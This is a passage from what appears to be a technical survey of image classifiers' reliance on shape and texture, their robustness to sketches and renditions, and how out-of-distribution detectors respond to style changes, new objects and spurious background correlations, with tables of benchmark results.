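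Kim and colleagues' replacement benchmark presents shape and texture separately. It has ten classes that people recognize by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognize by texture, such as brain coral. A network's score on each image is 1 divided by the rank it gives the correct label, so ranking that label second scores 1/2. ResNet-50's average texture score was 49% of the sum of its average shape and texture scores, whereas Kim and colleagues reported a 77% texture preference on the cue-conflict pictures. The near-equal scores suggest that ResNet-50 can use both kinds of evidence about equally well, but they don't show which it would follow when the two conflict. They also partly reflect the choice of classes, since Kim and colleagues picked ones whose cues networks could recognize.

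### Preferring a cue and depending on it

More basically, Burgert and colleagues object that a cue can determine the prediction when cues conflict without being necessary for recognition. Suppose a cat's shape adds 3 to the "cat" logit and its fur adds 4, while an elephant's skin adds 4 to the "elephant" logit. A cat shape with elephant skin gets 3 for "cat" and 4 for "elephant", so the network classifies it as an elephant. But if we erase the fur from an ordinary cat and put nothing in its place, "cat" still leads by 3 to 0, so the network classifies it correctly from shape alone.

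To measure dependence on each cue, Burgert and colleagues weakened one at a time in 800 ImageNet pictures from the same 16 categories. They disrupted the overall shape by cutting pictures into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and used a 6 by 6 grid to break up local shapes as well. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but tends to preserve edges, and removed colour by converting pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took part, and nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

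| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape. The modern training recipe distorts the training pictures in more varied ways and trains for longer. It more than doubled the performance ResNet-50 kept under the fine shuffle, bringing the network close to the vision transformer. CLIP came closest to people in every column.

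The comparison between columns is less reliable because the alterations differ in strength. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the original texture, while the fine shuffle left less than a fifth of the original shape. The shuffle also mixes pieces of object and background and creates sharp edges between tiles.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the alterations on a common scale. They describe each picture by a fixed set of measurements of its detail at several scales and positions, without using any of the tested networks. They then find the combinations of these measurements that best separate the 16 categories. *Separability*, J, is the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within the categories, and the damage done by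 an alteration is

damage = 1 − J(altered) / J(original)

Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to weaken texture and warped them to weaken shape, then compared accuracy at equal damage, where a fall in J from 2.0 to 1.2 counts as damage of 0.4. All five of their convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

But the common scale doesn't fully explain the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also used different alterations. In a pilot that used one fixed setting for each alteration, without matching them, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy under blur than under warping. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64.1% of its accuracy under blur and 72.3% under warping. Blur also damages shape. In a comparison by Burgert and colleagues, ordinary blur preserved 66% of the original shape by their measure, while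 their smoothing filter preserved 80%. Some of the accuracy loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to lost texture may therefore be due to lost contours.

Part of the dispute is over definitions. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, so they call a picture of many bottles side by side a "bottle texture". Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of each bottle as local shape. Geirhos and colleagues claimed that networks use local texture *instead of global shape*, and the basic ResNet-50 lost only 17% of its accuracy under the coarse shuffle, which disrupts global shape. It lost 72% under the fine shuffle, compared with 24% for people. The experiments consistently show that a network with basic ImageNet training depends heavily on small local details, but they don't settle how much of that detail is texture.

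Stylistic shift can hurt a classifier through its dependence on texture and its preference for texture over shape. A pencil sketch removes an object's usual texture and adds little in its place, so the loss of accuracy depends on how much the network relied on that texture. A car painted like a hot dog has a texture that suggests another class, so the loss also depends on whether the network classifies by texture or by shape when the two conflict.

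How much a classifier relies on texture or colour also depends on the subject. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on satellite and aerial images, smoothing the texture reduced its performance far more than it did on ordinary photographs. On most of their medical datasets, removing the colour caused a large drop in performance. A colour change caused by staining or the camera could therefore seriously affect a classifier of tissue samples, even if a similar change would hardly affect a classifier of cows.

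### Drawings and paintings of ImageNet objects

Two test sets measure accuracy on pictures made in media other than photography. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, sketches, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which has sketch-like pictures for all 1,000 classes.

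According to *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet misclassified 63.9% of the pictures in ImageNet-R. Larger networks trained only on ImageNet did only a little better, with error rates of 58.7% for ResNet-152 and 57.5% for the related ResNeXt-101, which has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that ImageNet-trained classifiers typically lose more than half of their accuracy on a group of shifted test sets.

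Measuring the drop in accuracy from photographs to renditions requires both sets to cover the same classes. A CLIP model in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) scored 61.6% on ImageNet photographs and 69.6% on ImageNet-R. Renditions are unlikely to be easier than photographs, so the higher score is more likely due to ImageNet-R having a fifth as many classes to confuse. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) avoids this problem by using photographs of the same 200 classes as the baseline and restricting the model's answers to those classes.

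ResNeXt-101 allows such a comparison between older and newer training. The older version learned only from ImageNet, while the newer one first learned from a collection of Instagram pictures about 1,000 times as large. The older version's error on photographs was 6.2%. This figure is evidently for the 200 classes, since *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports an error of 20.7% on all 1,000. The newer version's accuracy on photographs of the 200 classes is not published alongside these figures, but it can't exceed 100%, which limits how large the drop can be.

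| ResNeXt-101 | Photographs, 200 classes | ImageNet-R | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet only | 93.8% | 42.5% | 51.3 points |
| Trained on Instagram first | at most 100% | 75.8% | at most 24.2 points |

The Instagram pictures cut the drop in accuracy by more than half, whatever the exact accuracy on photographs. If that accuracy stayed at 93.8%, the remaining drop was 18 points.

CLIP, which learned from captioned web pictures, showed a similar improvement. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced it, reports that CLIP models narrowed the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on shifted test sets by up to 75%. However, *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found that classifiers trained on ImageNet labels beat CLIP on most robustness tests, the exceptions being ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. These accuracies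 all date from 2020 to 2023, and the best current models may do considerably better.

### Drawings in the training data

ImageNet's creators deliberately excluded renditions, but Instagram and the wider web are full of them. *The Many Faces of Robustness* gives this as a reason to be cautious about the Instagram result. If a network has trained on thousands of drawings of dogs, another such drawing doesn't test it on a new style.

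The corruption results fit this explanation. Pretraining ResNeXt-101 on Instagram pictures lowered its corruption error by about a fifth, from 66.7% to 51.7%, but lowered its error on ImageNet-R by well over half. If the extra pictures had simply made the network more robust in general, we might expect the two reductions to be closer in size.

CLIP differs from older classifiers in both its training data and its use of text, so the text could explain its greater robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) tested this by training CLIP models on ImageNet photographs with captions. These models were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same photographs, and both were far less robust than the original CLIP, so captions alone don't produce the improvement.

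CLIP may also do well on sketches because its web training data contain near-copies of the test pictures. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* tested this by removing the 8.3 million pictures most similar to ImageNet-Sketch from LAION-200M, a collection of about 200 million captioned web pictures. The remaining pictures were no closer to the test set than ImageNet's own training photographs are. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell by 11% in relative terms, to 43.2%. That is still 70% of the model's accuracy on photographs, so near-copies explain only a small part of CLIP's success.

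But this experiment left many drawings in the training set. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) estimates that between 7.9% and 13.9% of LAION-200M consists of renditions, or at least 15.8 million pictures. Even if all 8.3 million deleted pictures were renditions, more than 7 million remained.

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* trains CLIP models on a version of LAION with only natural photographs. At every dataset size tested, these models did significantly worse on renditions, such as drawings and paintings, than CLIP models trained on equally large random samples of LAION. Replacing 13 or 16 million of the photographs with renditions greatly improved accuracy on renditions and made little difference on photographs. This is the most direct evidence that much of CLIP's accuracy on renditions comes from the range of styles in its training data, and not just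 the amount of data.

However, the training data need not include the exact style. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP on controlled mixtures of styles and tested it on a style missing from the mixture. More varied mixtures improved accuracy on the missing style. When that style was sketches, adding clip art and paintings helped most, while adding infographics and very quick doodles helped little or slightly lowered accuracy. When it was clip art, adding sketches helped most, which suggests that the two styles share visual features. Even models trained on the most varied mixtures were less accurate than a model whose training data included similar pictures in the test style.

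## Which changes detectors notice, and why

A photograph of a sheep and a pencil sketch of a cow are both out-of-distribution for a classifier that learned cows and horses from photographs. A detector meant to catch new objects should flag only the sheep, but many detectors respond to the sketch at least as strongly.

A high AUROC for a change means that the detector responds to it. A user wants that response for the sheep but not necessarily for the sketch.

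### Photographs, sketches and doodles

Yang and colleagues credit Hsu and colleagues with being the first to consider covariate shift in OOD detection. In a 2020 experiment, Hsu and colleagues used DomainNet, which has pictures of 345 kinds of object in several media. They divided the classes into group A (173) and group B (172), and trained a ResNet-34 only on photographs from group A. Compared with these training images, photographs from group B change only the object, sketches from group A change only the style, and sketches from group B change both. They used infographics and quick doodles in the same way as sketches, although an infographic usually also adds text and other surroundings.

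They compared four scores, none of them tuned on OOD pictures. Two were MSP and the Mahalanobis score. The third, ODIN, divides the logits by a large constant (here 1,000) before softmax. It also changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, because this tends to help in-distribution pictures more. Their own method uses a similar pixel change but computes each logit as a quotient:

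logit for class i = hᵢ(x) / g(x)

Here hᵢ is the cosine of the angle between the picture's features and a learned vector for class i, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the same features. If a training picture is unusual, hᵢ may stay low, but the network can still produce a large logit by making g small. For example, hᵢ = 0.8 with g = 0.1 gives a logit of 8, and so does hᵢ = 0.4 with g = 0.05. The detector ignores g and uses the largest hᵢ, so it can tell these two cases apart.

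The table gives the AUROC for each change.

| Pictures | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Hsu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New objects, photographs | 75.1% | 69.9% | 53.6% | 69.8% |
| Known objects, sketches | 75.5% | 80.7% | 59.5% | 84.5% |
| New objects, sketches | 81.8% | 85.7% | 60.4% | 89.1% |
| Known objects, infographics | 79.6% | 82.7% | 81.5% | 89.0% |
| New objects, infographics | 82.1% | 85.3% | 80.9% | 90.9% |
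| Known objects, doodles | 78.8% | 96.4% | 67.4% | 96.9% |
| New objects, doodles | 80.5% | 96.9% | 66.1% | 97.4% |

Hsu and colleagues conclude that a new object alone is the hardest change to detect, a new style alone is easier, and the two together are easiest. Their own method's results fit this order well. MSP's results fit it less well, since MSP scores almost the same on new objects in photographs (75.1%) as on known objects in sketches (75.5%).

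MSP was also the best of the four scores on new objects in photographs. The paper's method scored 9 points higher than MSP on sketches of known objects but about 5 points lower on photographs of new ones. Much of the gap between detecting style changes and detecting new objects therefore comes from the choice of score.

The method would mostly detect doodles, even if a user wanted it to detect new objects. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary photographs, it accepted 86% of photographs of new objects, 62.5% of sketches of known objects and only 17% of doodles of known objects.

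Once an image's style has changed, a new object makes it only slightly easier to detect as out-of-distribution. With the paper's method, a new object raised the AUROC by 4.6 points for sketches, 1.9 for infographics and 0.5 for doodles. The gain shrinks partly because doodles of known objects already scored 96.9%, which left little room for improvement.

Every change of medium made new objects easier to detect, but Long and colleagues found the opposite for most detectors on the real pictures in ImageNet-21K. The results probably differ because sketches and doodles look much less like photographs than anything common in ImageNet-21K does.

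### A fixed order, or only closeness?

Techapanurak and Okatani (2021), in *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, report that the order of difficulty does not hold in their results, where difficulty depends on how close the classes are to each other and how close the domains are. They also question the categories. They find it unclear whether a picture of a sofa, given to a dog-breed app, has only a new object or a new style as well. In their view, the application alone determines what counts as a class and what counts as a domain.

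Some new objects are much easier to detect than others. In one set of experiments, networks pretrained on ImageNet were each trained further on dogs, plant seedlings, food, birds or cars. When a network received pictures from one of the other four datasets, detection was close to perfect. When a network trained on 20 dog breeds received pictures of five new breeds, MSP had an AUROC of 88.7%, compared with 61.1% without pretraining. ImageNet contains some of the five "new" breeds, which may account for part of the difference.

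These results show that new objects are not always hard to detect. They are weaker evidence of when a new style is harder to detect than a new object, because Techapanurak and Okatani measured the two differently. For changes of style and image quality, they averaged the detector's scores over a set of pictures and trained a small network to predict the classifier's error rate from that average. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, the predictions based on MSP were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and those based on the Mahalanobis score by 15.1. They did not report how well a detector separates individual pictures for these changes, so neither figure can be compared with an AUROC of 88.7%.

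There is also a theoretical reason to doubt a fixed order. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, cite a classical formula for the lowest error rate that any detector can reach when half of the pictures come from each distribution:

lowest error = ½ × (1 − TV)

TV is the *total variation distance* between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Even the best possible detector misclassifies 40% of the pictures when TV is 0.2, and 5% when it is 0.9. The formula has no term for the kind of change, so a subtle change of style can be harder or easier to detect than an obvious new object.

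The formula limits how well a detector can do but does not predict how well a particular one will do. TV is very hard to estimate for photographs, and a detector that uses only the classifier's outputs can miss a difference obvious in the pixels. Hsu and colleagues found their order using photographs, sketches and doodles with these four scores, so it may not hold for other images or scores.

### Several changes, one classifier

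Comparisons are more reliable when the classifier and the ordinary pictures stay the same. Wang and colleagues tested one ResNet-50 for ImageNet and another for bird species. The bird classifier learned some of the 200 species in CUB, a collection of bird photographs, and the rest served as new objects. The table gives the AUROC for each change, but rows for different classifiers are not comparable.

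| Classifier | Change | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | corruptions (ImageNet-C) | 64.6% | 67.9% | 68.1% |
| ImageNet | renditions (ImageNet-R) | 80.5% | 86.7% | 87.0% |
| ImageNet | new classes, easy | 80.2% | 80.3% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet | new classes, hard | 75.0% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
| Birds | Waterbirds, easy | 81.7% | 81.9% | 82.5% |
| Birds | Waterbirds, hard | 75.3% | 75.2% | 74.6% |
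| Birds | new species, easy | 88.1% | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| Birds | new species, hard | 79.4% | 79.3% | 79.1% |

With the maximum logit, the paintings, toys and other renditions in ImageNet-R were easier to detect than either group of new classes. The corrupted photographs in ImageNet-C were harder to detect than both groups. ImageNet-C includes mild corruptions as well as severe ones, and a slightly blurred photograph is still close to the original. Covariate shift is therefore not consistently easier or harder to detect than semantic shift.

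Switching from MSP to the maximum logit raised the AUROC by 6.2 points on renditions and 3.3 on corruptions, but changed it by about 0.2 points or less in every other row. Similarly, on DomainNet, ODIN and the method of Hsu and colleagues both improved on MSP when the style changed but not when only the object did.

Yang and colleagues compared the two changes directly. In their test, a detector should accept altered pictures of known objects and flag the photographs of new objects in ImageNet-OOD. The figures are AUROCs averaged over 13 convolutional networks.

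| Known objects shown in | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corrupted photographs | 55.5% | 52.3% | 51.5% | 46.4% |
| renditions (ImageNet-R) | 48.0% | 40.4% | 38.9% | 35.9% |
| sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | 46.4% | 41.0% | 39.9% | 31.8% |

All four scores were below 50% on renditions and sketches. ViM, which combines the energy score with a measure of unusual features, rated a sketch of a known object as less familiar than a photograph of a new object in about two out of three pairs. MSP came closest to 50%, the result expected by chance, but a good detector of new objects would be close to 100%. The newer scores did worse than MSP.

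### Why the bird backgrounds are hard to interpret

On Waterbirds, a new background seems harder to detect than a new species, by 6.4 points in the easy group and about 4 in the hard group, but the pictures may change more than the background.

Wang and colleagues sort the unseen species into easy and hard by how similar their visual attributes are to those of the training species. Their description of the datasets does not define these labels for Waterbirds. The labels probably still refer to the birds, since backgrounds such as beaches and forests have no attributes like beak shape to compare. In that case, the pictures would show unseen species on new backgrounds, so both the object and the background would change. The paper's tables do not settle this, because one lists Waterbirds under covariate shift and another lists the same figures under semantic shift.

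If the birds are unseen species, new backgrounds would have made easy new species harder to detect, lowering the AUROC from 88.3% to 81.9%. If the birds belong to known species, the 81.9% measures the response to new backgrounds.

Pasting artefacts also complicate these results. In the usual Waterbirds experiments, the training pictures contain the artefacts too, but here the classifier was trained on unaltered bird photographs, so a detector may respond to the pasted edges as much as to the background. The Waterbirds figures alone can't separate the two effects, which makes them weak evidence of how strongly detectors respond to a background. Testing the detector on birds pasted onto their usual kind of background would show how much the pasting contributes.

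### What early and late layers respond to

The early layers of a convolutional network respond to edges, colours and fine patterns in small areas, and the later layers combine these into parts and whole objects. Redrawing a photograph as a sketch changes the edges, colours and patterns almost everywhere. A photograph of a sheep in a pasture has much the same kinds of edges and colours as one of a cow, but they fit together differently. A new style should therefore affect the early layers strongly, while a new object should affect mainly the later ones.

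Wang and colleagues looked for this pattern in a small ResNet-18 trained on four CIFAR-10 classes. They recorded each picture's strongest activation at the end of each of the network's four blocks. In the early blocks, pictures of the other six CIFAR-10 classes produced almost the same range of activations as pictures of the known classes, and they began to differ only later in the network. Pictures of house numbers, which have very different colours and patterns from CIFAR-10 photographs, produced very different activations in the early blocks.

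This supports only part of the explanation. House numbers differ from the training pictures in both object and style, so the experiment does not test a known object in a new style. The house numbers also looked more like the training pictures in the later blocks. MSP, maximum logit and energy are all computed from the network's outputs, so a difference in the early layers helps these scores only if it is still present there.

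A change of style could affect a classifier's outputs by weakening the evidence for the right class. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier proposal that unfamiliar pictures don't activate the network features that known classes normally activate. A sketch of a cow shows no hide, so any features that respond to hide stay weak and the logit for "cow" is lower. A fur seal, by contrast, activates most of the features that a sea lion does.

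Suppose a photograph of a cow gives the logits 12, 5 and 4, and a sketch of the same cow gives 6, 2.5 and 2. The maximum logit drops by half, but MSP drops only from 99.9% to 95.4%, which is still normal for many photographs. If sketches often shrink the logits like this, it would explain why the maximum logit did better than MSP on ImageNet-R but not on new classes.

Training can also change what a detector responds to. *Outlier Exposure* adds pictures from outside the known classes to the training set and teaches the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for those pictures. Wang and colleagues found that MSP's average AUROC for a CIFAR-10 classifier rose from 93.4% to 98.6% on six OOD datasets with 300,000 extra pictures. The later layers of the network also separated OOD pictures more clearly.

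On ImageNet, the method had mixed effects. When the extra training pictures were photographs of places, the AUROC of the maximum logit rose from 80.3% to 82.4% on easy new classes but fell from 86.7% to 80.5% on renditions. Performance tended to be worse when the test pictures were further from the extra training pictures. How easy a change is to detect therefore depends partly on which outliers the classifier was trained on.

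### Matched distances

Renditions might be easier to detect than new objects simply because they differ more from the training photographs. Yang and colleagues tested this by comparing pictures at similar distances from ImageNet-1K. They measured the distance from each test picture to its closest ImageNet-1K picture, using the features of a separate network trained without labels on a different collection of photographs. They then divided ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 subsets each, grouping pictures with similar distances.

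More distant subsets were generally easier to detect, especially with the energy score, ViM and ReAct, which caps unusually large features. But these three scores also detected renditions better than new objects at similar distances. To test the difference, Yang and colleagues fitted a straight line to each dataset:

AUROC = β × distance + α

The constant α represents the part of detection that distance does not explain. With the energy score, its 95% confidence interval was 85.0% to 87.4% for renditions and 75.5% to 77.9% for new objects. The intervals did not overlap for ViM or ReAct either, but they did for MSP, so the test showed no significant difference between renditions and new objects for that score.

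This is better evidence than a comparison of two unmatched datasets, but the matching is imperfect. The neural network used to measure distance may have its own sensitivity to style, so equal distances need not mean equal visible change. Also, α is the line's predicted AUROC at a distance of zero, so if the lines have different slopes, the gap between them is different at other distances. However, the renditions were also easier to detect in the plotted data, so the result does not rest on α alone.

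### A zoomed ostrich and untrained networks

A much smaller change can also lower a detector's score. Yang and colleagues started with an ImageNet photograph of an ostrich that a ResNet-50 classified correctly with almost 100% confidence. All four scores ranked it above 99% of the new objects in ImageNet-OOD. When they zoomed in on the ostrich, the classifier was still correct, with 98% confidence, but the four rankings fell by very different amounts.

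| Score | New objects ranked below the zoomed ostrich |
|---|---|
| MSP | 95.3% |
| Energy | 83.7% |
| ViM | 61.6% |
| ReAct | 61.4% |

After the zoom, ViM scored nearly four in ten photographs of new objects as more familiar than the correctly classified ostrich. This is only one picture, so it shows that such a drop can happen but not how often. Zooming changes the object's size and cuts away some of the surroundings, and either could have lowered the scores, but it doesn't introduce a new style or background.

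The last test applied seven detectors to five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has not learned any distribution, so Yang and colleagues argue that a well-behaved detector should score about 50% on every comparison. The detectors scored close to 50% on ImageNet-OOD. They scored above 50% on heavily blurred photographs, which means that they treated them as OOD, and below 50% on photographs with heavy noise, which means that they treated them as more in-distribution than the originals. The pattern was similar for other untrained convolutional networks, except for ViM on one of them.

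These results show that blur and noise can shift a detector's score before the network has learned anything about objects. New objects in ordinary photographs hardly shift it, which fits the idea that these photographs have familiar image statistics.

But the direction of the effect is a problem for the simplest version of that explanation. Untrained networks tended to rate the renditions in ImageNet-R as *in-distribution*, whereas trained networks rate them as OOD. These networks are therefore somewhat sensitive to image statistics even before training, but training must determine whether a drawing raises or lowers the score. The account based on missing features can explain this, because only a trained network has features that respond to fur or hide.

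### Similar in looks or similar in meaning

Techapanurak and Okatani say that detection depends on how close two classes are, which could mean that the classes look alike or that they are related in meaning. Classes with related meanings often look alike, as fur seals and sea lions do. But "basin" and "lakeside" are far apart in WordNet and can still look identical in photographs.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference by pairing images from ImageNet-OOD with the closest images in ImageNet-1K. The new objects include fried eggs and capacitors, and their closest matches usually look much the same but show a different object. A detector that relies on overall appearance therefore has little evidence that such an image is new, even when its object is unrelated to any training class.

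New classes are still somewhat harder to detect when they are closer in meaning to the training classes. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the maximum logit scored 80.3% on the easy new classes and 75.1% on the hard ones, which are closer to the training classes in WordNet. Related classes also tend to look alike, so the detector may be responding to appearance rather than meaning. Separating the two effects would require new classes that are related to the training classes but look different from them, and unrelated classes that look similar.

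### Detecting a change of style on purpose

Researchers designed most of these scores to detect new objects, and the scores respond to style as a side effect. Gabetni and colleagues instead set out to detect covariate shift. They use features from the sixth block of a pretrained vision transformer because this intermediate layer captures such shifts well. Their choice fits the idea that style information is easier to find before the end of the network.

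Their method starts with some pictures known to be in-distribution and a larger unlabelled mixture of ordinary and shifted pictures. It works in several steps:

- It marks the unlabelled pictures closest to the known ones as ordinary and the most distant ones as shifted.
- For each remaining picture, it subtracts the average distance to its nearest neighbours in the ordinary group from the average distance to those in the shifted group.
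- It adds the pictures with the highest results to the ordinary group and those with the lowest to the shifted group, then repeats the process.
- It stops when the variety of pictures in the shifted group, measured by how their features spread out in different directions, levels off.
- Finally, it trains a classifier to separate the two groups.

Suppose a picture's average distance is 0.9 to its neighbours in the shifted group and 0.5 to those in the ordinary group. Subtracting the second distance from the first gives 0.4, which suggests the picture is ordinary. Swapping the distances gives −0.4, which suggests it is shifted. Unlike MSP or energy, the method needs a batch of unlabelled pictures from the new setting before it can score any of them.

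Gabetni and colleagues report that standard OOD detectors are ineffective at finding covariate shifts that affect the whole image. The apparent conflict with the energy score's AUROC of 87% on ImageNet-R may arise because their benchmarks also include AI-generated pictures, which can look much more like ordinary photographs than a sketch or a plush toy does. Detectors can miss subtle changes of style that they are meant to find, and can also flag obvious ones that the user wants them to ignore.

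Most direct comparisons between changes of style and changes of object used networks trained only on photographs. The results may not hold for a model such as CLIP, which was also trained on millions of drawings and other renditions. A sketch of a cow is probably more similar to CLIP's training data than to that of a ResNet trained on ImageNet, so a detector based on CLIP could respond less to the sketch without responding any more to a new object such as a sheep.

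## When an unknown object appears on a familiar background

A classifier of waterbirds and landbirds has no correct label for a boat on a lake. The boat is a semantic shift, so the system should flag it. But if most of the waterbirds in the training pictures were on water, the lake is part of the evidence that the classifier uses for "waterbird".

In the earlier example with 95% of birds on their usual backgrounds, water favoured "waterbird" by 19 to 1. If the boat's shape favours neither class, the background alone gives "waterbird" a probability of 95%. The waterbird on land in that example got 32% for "waterbird" and 68% for "landbird". With any threshold between 68% and 95%, an MSP detector accepts the boat and flags the waterbird.

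### Invariant and environmental features

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe such pictures with a simple model:

x = τ(z_inv, z_e)

Here z_inv denotes the *invariant features*, the cues essential to the label, such as the shape of a bird's beak. The *environmental features*, z_e, are cues such as water that occur with the label in training but are not essential to it. Such a link, like the one between water and "waterbird", is called a *spurious correlation*. The function τ turns z_inv and z_e into the pixels of the image x.

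The model gives two kinds of unknown input:

- *Spurious OOD* inputs have environmental features from the training data but no invariant features of any training class. The boat on water is an example.
- *Non-spurious OOD* inputs have neither, like a cat indoors.

Both are semantic shifts, and "spurious" refers to the correlation, not to the input. A spurious OOD image really is outside the training distribution.

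### Lakes without birds

Ming and colleagues tested the effect of the correlation by training a ResNet-18 on three versions of Waterbirds, with 50%, 70% or 90% of the birds on their usual background. Their spurious OOD inputs were photographs of land and water from Places. The non-spurious ones were house numbers and pictures from two scene collections, LSUN and iSUN. The table gives the FPR95 of the energy score, averaged over four training runs.

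| Birds on their usual background | Spurious OOD | Non-spurious OOD |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% |

The classifier usually labelled the unknown pictures according to their background. It labelled 93.9% of those with water "waterbird" and 80.7% of those with land "landbird". An ordinary accuracy test would hardly have revealed this, since accuracy on birds fell only from 96.9% to 94.7% as the correlation increased.

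But the correlation can't be the only cause of the detection errors. In the 50% version, water is equally common behind both kinds of bird, so it doesn't help tell them apart, yet the detector still accepted spurious inputs three times as often as non-spurious ones. A photo of a lake looks more like a Waterbirds picture than a photo of a house number does, whether or not the background predicts the label.

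The effect of a stronger correlation on spurious inputs is also uncertain. The whole rise came between correlations of 50% and 70%, and each figure has a standard deviation of more than 12 points across the four runs. Non-spurious inputs had a larger rise, of 32 points, even though their backgrounds were supposed to be unfamiliar. This may be because a network that relies on the background learns less about birds, which would make every kind of unknown picture harder to detect.

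The test pictures show only backgrounds, with no birds or boats. A boat could itself be evidence for or against "waterbird", so 74.2% is best read as the error rate for backgrounds alone.

Ming and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart on coloured backgrounds, then tested it with other digits on the same background colours. The FPR95 was 5.4% when digit and colour were uncorrelated, and rose to 13.5% and then 30.5% as the correlation strengthened. This is clearer evidence that the correlation itself makes unknown objects harder to detect, although coloured digits are much simpler than photographs.

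The environmental feature can also be a trait of the subject, such as gender. Ming and colleagues trained a classifier to tell grey hair from other hair in CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities. Men made up 82.9% of the grey-haired examples. They then tested the classifier on bald men, who have no hair to classify, and it labelled 86.5% of them grey-haired. The energy score had an FPR95 of 71.3% on these images, compared with 13.9% on non-spurious inputs. But the non-spurious inputs were again pictures of house numbers and scenes, which differ from portraits in far more than gender.

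Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a closer comparison for the coloured digits. They trained their classifier on red and green digits and used blue digits, instead of photographs, as the non-spurious inputs. Across the coloured digits, Waterbirds and CelebA, detectors generally still did worse when the unknown input shared the familiar colour, background or gender.

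### How a background can produce 99% confidence

Ming and colleagues also prove that a classifier can be highly confident about an input with no features of any known class. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- There are two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and a share η of the training pictures belongs to the first.
- Both kinds of feature follow bell curves. For y = 1, the invariant features centre on a vector μ_inv and the environmental ones on μ_e. For y = −1, the centres are −μ_inv and −μ_e.
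- The invariant features have the same centre and variance in every training environment. The environmental features have a different centre μ_e and variance σ_e² in each.
- There are no more environments than environmental features, and the centres μ_e are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.
- The unknown object's features are at right angles to μ_inv, so they are no evidence for either class.

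Under these assumptions, there is a weighted sum of the environmental features, s = p·z_e, that is equally informative about the class in every environment. The weights p form a unit vector, and the constant β = p·μ_e / σ_e² measures how informative s is. Some training methods are meant to exclude the background by finding rules that work equally well in every environment, but they could still keep a rule based on s.

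The probability follows from comparing two bell curves. In the first class, s has an average of m = p·μ_e and a variance of v = σ_e², while in the second its average is −m. Dividing the height of one curve at s by the height of the other gives odds of e^(2ms/v). Since β = m/v, the logarithm of these odds is 2βs. The class frequencies add log(η / (1 − η)) and the unknown object adds nothing, so

P(y = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2βs + log(η / (1 − η))))

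Suppose the classes are equally common and β = 1. The last term is then zero, and the log odds are 2s. A probability of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, whose logarithm is about 4.60, so a background signal of s = 2.30 is enough to reach 99%. A classifier that used only the invariant features would give this input a probability of 50%.

The theorem proves that such inputs exist, but not that they are common. Even with β fixed at 1, the fraction of backgrounds from the first class that have a signal of at least 2.30 varies with m and v. It is about one in ten when m = v = 1, about eight in ten when m = v = 4, and almost zero when m = v = 0.25.

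The theorem also doesn't show that training a real network would produce this classifier. A network's features may not follow bell curves, and a real boat is unlikely to be exactly neutral between two kinds of bird. The result concerns the classifier's probability, which some detectors don't use. Suppose the two classes centre on 4 and −4 along an invariant feature, each with a standard deviation of 1. An unknown object at 0 is four standard deviations from both, so a detector that measures distance could flag it even if the background makes the classifier 99% confident.

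### Do features help?

On the 70% version of Waterbirds, the detectors that use the network's features almost solved the non-spurious case but not the spurious one. The Gram score in this table checks whether pairs of features occur together about as strongly as in training pictures. The figures are FPR95.

| Score | Reads | Spurious OOD | Non-spurious OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | outputs | 74.7% | 47.5% |
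| Energy | outputs | 74.2% | 37.4% |
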